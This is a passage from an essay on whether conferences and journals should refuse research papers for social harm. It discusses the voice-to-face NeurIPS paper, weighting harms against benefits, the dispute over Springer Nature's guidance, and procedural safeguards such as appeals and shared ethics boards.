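The Stanford panel also considered the argument that refusal is pointless. One team wanted to develop AI models for interpreting images of the earth, and argued that authoritarian governments already had the resources to build such tools for surveillance. The panellists replied that the team was assuming those governments would find other data more attractive than the team's. They still let the project go ahead without asking for a further response.

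The panel supported every project, so its record shows how review can change research but not whether it can stop any. The process also doesn't settle how to weigh harm against benefit. One medical researcher complained that it did not help with deciding "whether the positives outweigh the negatives". But an early panel, unlike a conference, could ask the voice-imitation team to develop a detector alongside the method, which would make a defence more likely before there was anything to publish.

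Some funders are poorly placed to do this. Prunkl and colleagues note that funders usually ask grant applicants about benefits to society, so applicants have little reason to mention dangers.

### What refusal costs

*N* already accounts for the benefits of the harmful paper itself, so *C* covers other losses, including mistaken refusals. In the earlier example of 1,000 papers, which assumed that no refused paper leaks, the panel prevented 480 units of harm and gave up about 200 units of good. If *q* is 0.9 and *a* is 0.1 for every paper, both figures fall by 81%, to about 91 and 38. Leakage therefore cuts the net gain from about 280 units to just over 50, but it doesn't change the error rate at which the losses cancel the gains.

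Other drawbacks of refusal stay the same however many papers leak. Reviewers spend as many hours on each decision, and a young researcher may still miss out on a job for lack of the publication. When *q* is high, these drawbacks can easily outweigh the harm prevented, and the case for refusal then depends on deterrence, for which there is little evidence. Prunkl and colleagues feared that even asking for impact statements might divide researchers along political lines. Rejecting sound papers would probably divide them more.

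Refusal could also make research harder to monitor. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that open publication lets outsiders see some of what laboratories are doing, which they need to know to hold the laboratories to account. If conferences kept refusing a company's papers, the company could continue the work without writing about it, and the public would get no warning about a method the company still had.

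## Whose values decide what counts as harm?

Two reviewers could agree on everything that will happen after a conference publishes a paper and still disagree about whether the paper does net harm. Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had looked into companies' questionable marketing claims. The researcher thought the findings were true but chose not to publish them because they would damage those companies' business. Somebody else might count the same damage as a benefit to customers, and no forecast could settle which of them is right.

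### A program that draws a face from a voice

At NeurIPS 2019, Wen, Singh and Raj presented *Face Reconstruction from Voice using Generative Adversarial Networks*, which describes a program that generates a picture of a face from a recording of a stranger's voice. They used about 149,000 recordings and 140,000 photographs of 1,225 people. One part of the program reduces a recording to 64 numbers, and another turns those numbers into a small picture. During training, two more parts check whether the picture looks like a real face and whether it looks like the right person. The faces generally fit the speaker's age and gender, but Wen and colleagues acknowledged that they looked like someone other than the speaker.

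The reviews that NeurIPS (2019) published cover only the science. One reviewer found the paper thought-provoking. Another wanted more experiments, and noticed that the program did only slightly better than chance when matching a voice to one of two faces of the same gender.

After the conference, Alex Hanna, a sociologist who then studied the ethics of AI at Google, attacked the paper on Twitter and argued that this line of research should not exist. Hanna, who is a trans woman, later gave four objections:

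- The paper's introduction lists gender among a person's "biophysical parameters", but gender is an identity, and it does not determine how a voice resonates in the skull.
- The program would probably work less well on the voices of trans people.
- Its mistakes could harm trans people by misrepresenting them.
- Somebody could use it for surveillance.

She imagined the police circulating a generated picture of a wanted trans person, whose old face would then follow them around the internet.

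Rita Singh, one of the paper's senior authors, replied that thousands of papers in hundreds of fields divide their results by gender. A reporter then showed her a tweet that asked readers to imagine the program producing the face they would least like to have. Singh said she could see why this was disturbing. As reassurance, she said that the pictures show people as male or female and not as transgender, and that their resolution is low.

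Singh's first reassurance might comfort somebody who fears that the program will expose them as transgender. To Hanna, it would describe the problem, since a program that can only draw men and women will draw some people as a gender they are not. An experiment could show how often this happens to trans speakers, but not whether an inaccurate picture wrongs them, or how seriously.

Improving the program would not have satisfied Hanna either. A more accurate version would misrepresent fewer people, but it would also be more useful for surveillance.

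### What a total leaves out

The definition of net harm adds up everybody's gains and losses, regardless of who gains and who loses. In 2019 a journal article about software that recognised Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean faces in photographs alarmed commenters on Reddit, because China was holding Uyghurs in camps. Suppose a paper of this kind brings many people small conveniences worth 90 in total and does harm of 60 to a persecuted minority. Its net benefit is 30. A reviewer who thinks harm to a persecuted minority should count double would put the net benefit at −30.

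Giving extra weight to the worst off does not always favor refusing to publish. Patients who have lost their speech may well be worse off than most victims of telephone fraud. The table shows how different weights affect the assessment of both papers.

| Paper | Everybody counts equally | Benefits count double | Harms count double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice imitation (benefits 40, harms 100) | −60 | −20 | −160 |
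| Recognising a minority's faces (benefits 90, harms 60) | +30 | +120 | −30 |

The voice-imitation paper is net harmful unless its benefits to patients count at least two and a half times as much as its harm to fraud victims. The other paper becomes net harmful if harm to the minority counts more than one and a half times as much as convenience for everybody else. Reviewers who never discuss weights in effect choose equal ones, which is also a moral position.

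### When rights and totals conflict

Some people would object to this arithmetic whatever the weights. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) distinguishes consequentialist ethics, which judges an act by its results, from deontological ethics, which starts from people's rights and duties. The paper presents dilemmas for security researchers in which the two approaches lead to different decisions.

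Kohno and colleagues imagine a case in which researchers discover a security flaw in a wireless medical device implanted in patients. The manufacturer has gone out of business, so nobody can repair the device. By assumption, no attacker will ever use the flaw, even if everyone knows about it. If the researchers tell the public, some frightened patients may have the device removed and lose its treatment. Publishing would therefore cause harm without preventing any, so a consequentialist would keep quiet. But patients arguably have a right to know about a defect in something inside their own bodies, and a researcher who puts that right first would publish.

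A paper on this flaw would be net harmful, yet respect for rights would be a reason to publish it. Respect for rights can also be a reason to reject a paper that does more good than harm. If software for recognising a minority's faces would help a government lock people up for their ethnicity, somebody who believes in rights would not accept the convenience of millions of other users as compensation. That person would reject the paper whether its net benefit was scored at +30 or +300.

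Kohno and colleagues deliberately left out the uncertainty of real cases, in which no committee knows that attackers will stay away. They also decline to say which approach is correct, and note that both come mainly from Western philosophy. The security researchers among them had repeatedly seen committee members fail to agree on whether a paper was ethical. Their practical point is that such a dispute is hard to resolve if some members are weighing results while others are defending rights and neither side has noticed. Once they notice, they can stop arguing about forecasts, although they still have to choose between the two approaches.

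USENIX's 2025 guidelines separate tangible harms, such as losing money, from violations of rights that leave nobody measurably worse off. USENIX asked authors whose analyses of harms and rights reached different conclusions to explain why they followed one over the other. The explanation makes their choice visible, but reviewers with other priorities can still reject it.

Political loyalties also affect these judgements. One person interviewed by Sri Ramulu and colleagues complained about people who would call it unethical to attack an American company's firewall but ethical to breach the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system, yet insist that ethics is clear-cut. A committee could defend both views by arguing that censorship violates rights and a company's firewall doesn't, but it would then be taking a position on Chinese policy while judging many authors who work in China.

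### Springer Nature's guidance on harm to groups

Scientific journals have already had a public dispute over this. On 18 August 2022, *Nature Human Behaviour* published an editorial, *Science must respect the dignity and rights of all humans*, to introduce guidance on protecting people who take no part in a study but may be harmed by its publication. Under the *Editorial Principles and Guidance* of Springer Nature, the journal's publisher, editors can ask authors for changes and, in severe cases, refuse or retract a paper. This applies even if a university ethics committee approved the research.

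The guidance covers four kinds of content:

- work that assumes one human group is inherently superior or inferior to another;
- work that undermines a group's rights and dignity, or "could reasonably be perceived" to do so;
- text or images that disparage people because of their group;
- work that presents one privileged perspective as if it held for everybody.

Editors can also refuse a paper on impact grounds if it carries a substantial risk of harm that outweighs its potential benefits. The guidance counts new knowledge as a benefit even when it has no obvious use. But none of the four categories requires editors to weigh harms against benefits. An editor could decide that a study of sex differences does more good than harm and still refuse it because readers could reasonably think it undermines women's dignity. The guidance therefore contains two tests, one that compares total harm with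 total benefit and one closer to rights, and has no rule for cases where they conflict.

The psychologist Steven Pinker called the journal "an enforcer of a political creed", and Greg Lukianoff, who heads the free-speech organisation FIRE, called its statement "an epistemic catastrophe", according to City Journal. In Quillette (2022), the social psychologist Bo Winegard accepted that ethics should protect research participants, but objected to extending that protection to everyone a finding might indirectly stigmatise. An essay published by FIRE endorsed his complaint that the terms are hopelessly vague.

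The journal replied that the guidelines were not mandatory and that editors from several journals had written them as a natural extension of established research ethics (The College Fix, *Publication emphasizes guidelines are not mandatory*). Stavroula Kousta, the journal's chief editor, argued that principles of benefit and harm should apply to all research about humans, not only to research with human participants. At a conference on censorship in January 2025, she retreated somewhat from the original statement, according to a critical blog post, *Nature Human Behavior is back, this time touting “allyship”* (2025). The journalist Jesse Singal was not reassured. The title of his piece, *You Can’t Write Vague And Censorship-Friendly Editorial Guidelines*, suggests he thinks editors can't write such rules and expect nobody to apply them.

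The defenders are right that research can hurt people who never took part in it. In the nineteenth century Edward Clarke, a Harvard professor, claimed that higher education made women infertile by diverting energy to the brain, and his bestselling book has been blamed for hardening opposition to women at universities. But his theory was false, so it is not an example of sound work that an editor should refuse. The critics' strongest objection is to wording that asks whether people could perceive a paper as undermining someone's rights. To answer that, an editor may only have to count complaints, whereas judging whether the paper does undermine those rights requires examining it.

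Most computing papers that could do serious harm fall outside the four categories. The voice-imitation paper doesn't disparage anyone, and an editor could reject it only by weighing its harms against its benefits. The voice-to-face paper might come under the second category, because it assigns people a gender based on their voices. Singh and Hanna would probably disagree about that too.

### Suppression with good intentions

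Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, argue that scientists themselves often suppress research, mainly to protect themselves, their colleagues or vulnerable groups. They cite a 1948 survey in which 17% of male and 25% of female clinical and abnormal psychologists wanted to censor Alfred Kinsey's research on sexual behaviour. Some feared that it would corrupt the young and the weak. Few people would now consider Kinsey's findings harmful in that way, which gives today's reviewers a reason to doubt some of their own convictions.

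Clark and colleagues define censorship as obstructing a scientific idea for reasons other than low quality. By that definition, refusing a paper because of its expected impact is always censorship, however dangerous the paper. Supporters of such refusals could accept the label and argue that some censorship is justified. Clark and colleagues write that the benefits of censorship may sometimes outweigh the costs, and that nobody has measured either properly.

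They also explain why moral rejections are hard to detect. Reviewers can nearly always find a flaw in a paper, so a reviewer who dislikes its conclusion can reject the paper for a weakness he would forgive elsewhere, perhaps without realising it. In one experiment they describe, researchers sent ethics boards proposals that were identical except for the group whose treatment they examined. The boards were more likely to reject a study of discrimination against white men than one of discrimination against women and minorities. The boards gave respectable reasons, such as a small sample, but did not apply them consistently. But researchers who write bad papers may also wrongly believe that they are being censored.

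Their article reviews other people's research and proposes more, so it can't show how common such suppression is. Two prominent critics of the Springer Nature guidance, Pinker and Winegard, also helped write it. The experiment with the ethics boards is still good evidence that people's sympathies can influence decisions that look technical.

This evidence can support either side. If reviewers' politics affect how they judge a sample size, they will surely affect how they judge social harm. Clark and colleagues note that most academics lean left, which puts some right-leaning ideas at risk, and that a right-leaning profession would threaten left-leaning ones. But if reviewers already reject papers on moral grounds while giving other reasons, a conference that makes them state their moral objections openly at least lets authors answer them.

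### Pressure from governments

A harm rule could also give outsiders a way to influence what scientists publish. Policymakers use research to decide who gets which rights, and an article in The Conversation warned that the Springer Nature guidance would encourage groups with economic, political or religious interests to demand action against findings they dislike.

American officials put pressure on scientific publishing several times in 2025. In February the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told its scientists to pull back papers awaiting publication so that the agency could remove terms such as "gender" and "transgender". In April Ed Martin, then the interim US attorney in Washington, wrote to medical journals, including *CHEST* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, questioning their neutrality and asking how they treated competing viewpoints. In August *Annals of Internal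 Medicine* refused a demand from Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, to retract a large Danish study that had found no link between aluminium in vaccines and chronic disease in children.

None of these officials needed a rule about social harm. Kennedy attacked the study's methods, and even a journal that reviews papers only on merit has to consider that kind of criticism. Merit-only review therefore doesn't keep governments away, but it does make them easier to answer. The editor of *Annals* could reply that the methods were sound and that nothing else mattered. A conference that refuses papers for harming society would have to explain to an official why the harm he complains of doesn't count, and its best argument may be that its members disagree with him.

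Private parties apply pressure too. Kohno and colleagues mention a lawsuit that kept a paper out of the USENIX Security conference in 2013, and the paper appeared only two years later.

Officials will find it harder to misuse a conference's power to reject harmful papers if that power covers only specific harms, such as fraud. An official can easily claim that a paper on evading internet censorship damages "society" or "national dignity", but he would find it much harder to argue that the paper helps anybody commit fraud.

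### The value choice in merit-only review

Supporters of refusal reply that judging papers on merit alone is also a moral position. A conference that ignores harm to fraud victims has decided that their losses should not affect what it rewards. It also judges merit partly by novelty and interest, which Clark and colleagues describe as often ambiguous and subjective. A committee that finds face recognition exciting and wheelchair software dull has chosen whose problems deserve attention.

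This reply defeats the claim that merit-only review is neutral, but it doesn't show that the two policies are equally contentious. Hanna and Singh could probably agree on whether the voice-to-face experiments support the paper's claims, but they could not have agreed on whether the paper wronged trans people. A field whose members come from many countries and hold many political views has a practical reason to prefer questions about evidence. However, the people harmed by a sound paper bear the consequences of that preference and have no part in the decision.

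### What procedure can do

A conference that wants to keep the power to refuse papers could adopt safeguards against misusing it. These safeguards are better at preventing arbitrary decisions than at resolving disagreements about values.

When conferences publish their criteria, authors can object to them before a decision affects their work. The security conference CCS, for example, invited public comments on a draft of its 2026 call for papers. But criteria help only if they are stable and specific. Half of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed complained that conferences change their ethics rules every year, and authors can learn very little from a phrase like "could reasonably be perceived" even if it never changes.

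Reviewers from affected groups would know things that other reviewers miss. Trans reviewers might have noticed that the voice-to-face program would draw some trans people with a face like the one they had before transitioning. Sri Ramulu and colleagues found that some researchers who study prisoners or victims of domestic abuse already ask charities and similar organisations to approve their plans. But one trans reviewer can't speak for all trans people, and the patients who would benefit from voice imitation are as much an affected group as the people fraudsters would use it to rob. Such reviewers should therefore advise on the decision but not have a veto.

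Hantke and colleagues told their interviewees to ignore practical obstacles and rate possible reforms from 1 to 5. Adding ethics experts to review committees scored 4.6. USENIX Security tried this in 2025 by pairing philosophers with technical reviewers, and the two interviewees who mentioned the experiment said it worked well. A philosopher can show a committee that its members are using different frameworks, but has no special right to choose between those frameworks.

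The best way to limit the influence of any one set of values is to set a high burden of proof. A conference could choose to refuse a paper only if it is net harmful under every reasonable weighting. This rule would exclude the voice-imitation paper in the table above, because its total is negative in all three columns and people of nearly every political persuasion regard fraud as a harm. It would allow the paper on recognising a minority's faces, because its total is positive in two columns.

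Requiring broad agreement that a paper is harmful protects authors from a committee's prejudices, but it has a serious drawback, because it also protects papers whose victims are few or unpopular. A conference could add an exception for work whose main use would be to violate basic rights, though reviewers would have to agree on which rights are basic.

With written reasons, others can check whether a committee treats similar papers alike. Hantke and colleagues recommend that conferences publish anonymised accounts of ethical rejections so that other researchers can learn where the limits are. Some of their interviewees worried about the extra work and about recording sensitive details, such as a minor breach of the law. The reasons for rejecting a dangerous paper might also have to leave out the danger. And a committee can give good reasons that are not its real ones, as the ethics boards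 that cited small samples did. An organiser could occasionally test for this as the experimenters did, by submitting two versions of an invented paper that differ only in the group they concern.

An appeal lets authors correct a factual mistake, like the American reviewer's assumption about shared student rooms. It should go to people who took no part in the first decision, and a conference with a fixed date may have to postpone the paper to its next round while they consider it. Appeals are less useful in disputes about values, since a second panel will uphold the decision if it shares the first panel's outlook, and may reverse it without finding any error if it doesn't. Hantke and colleagues' interviewees liked the idea of one ethics board for all four leading security conferences, and rated it 4.0. A shared board would make decisions more consistent, but an author whose values differ from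 the board's would have no other leading security conference to try.
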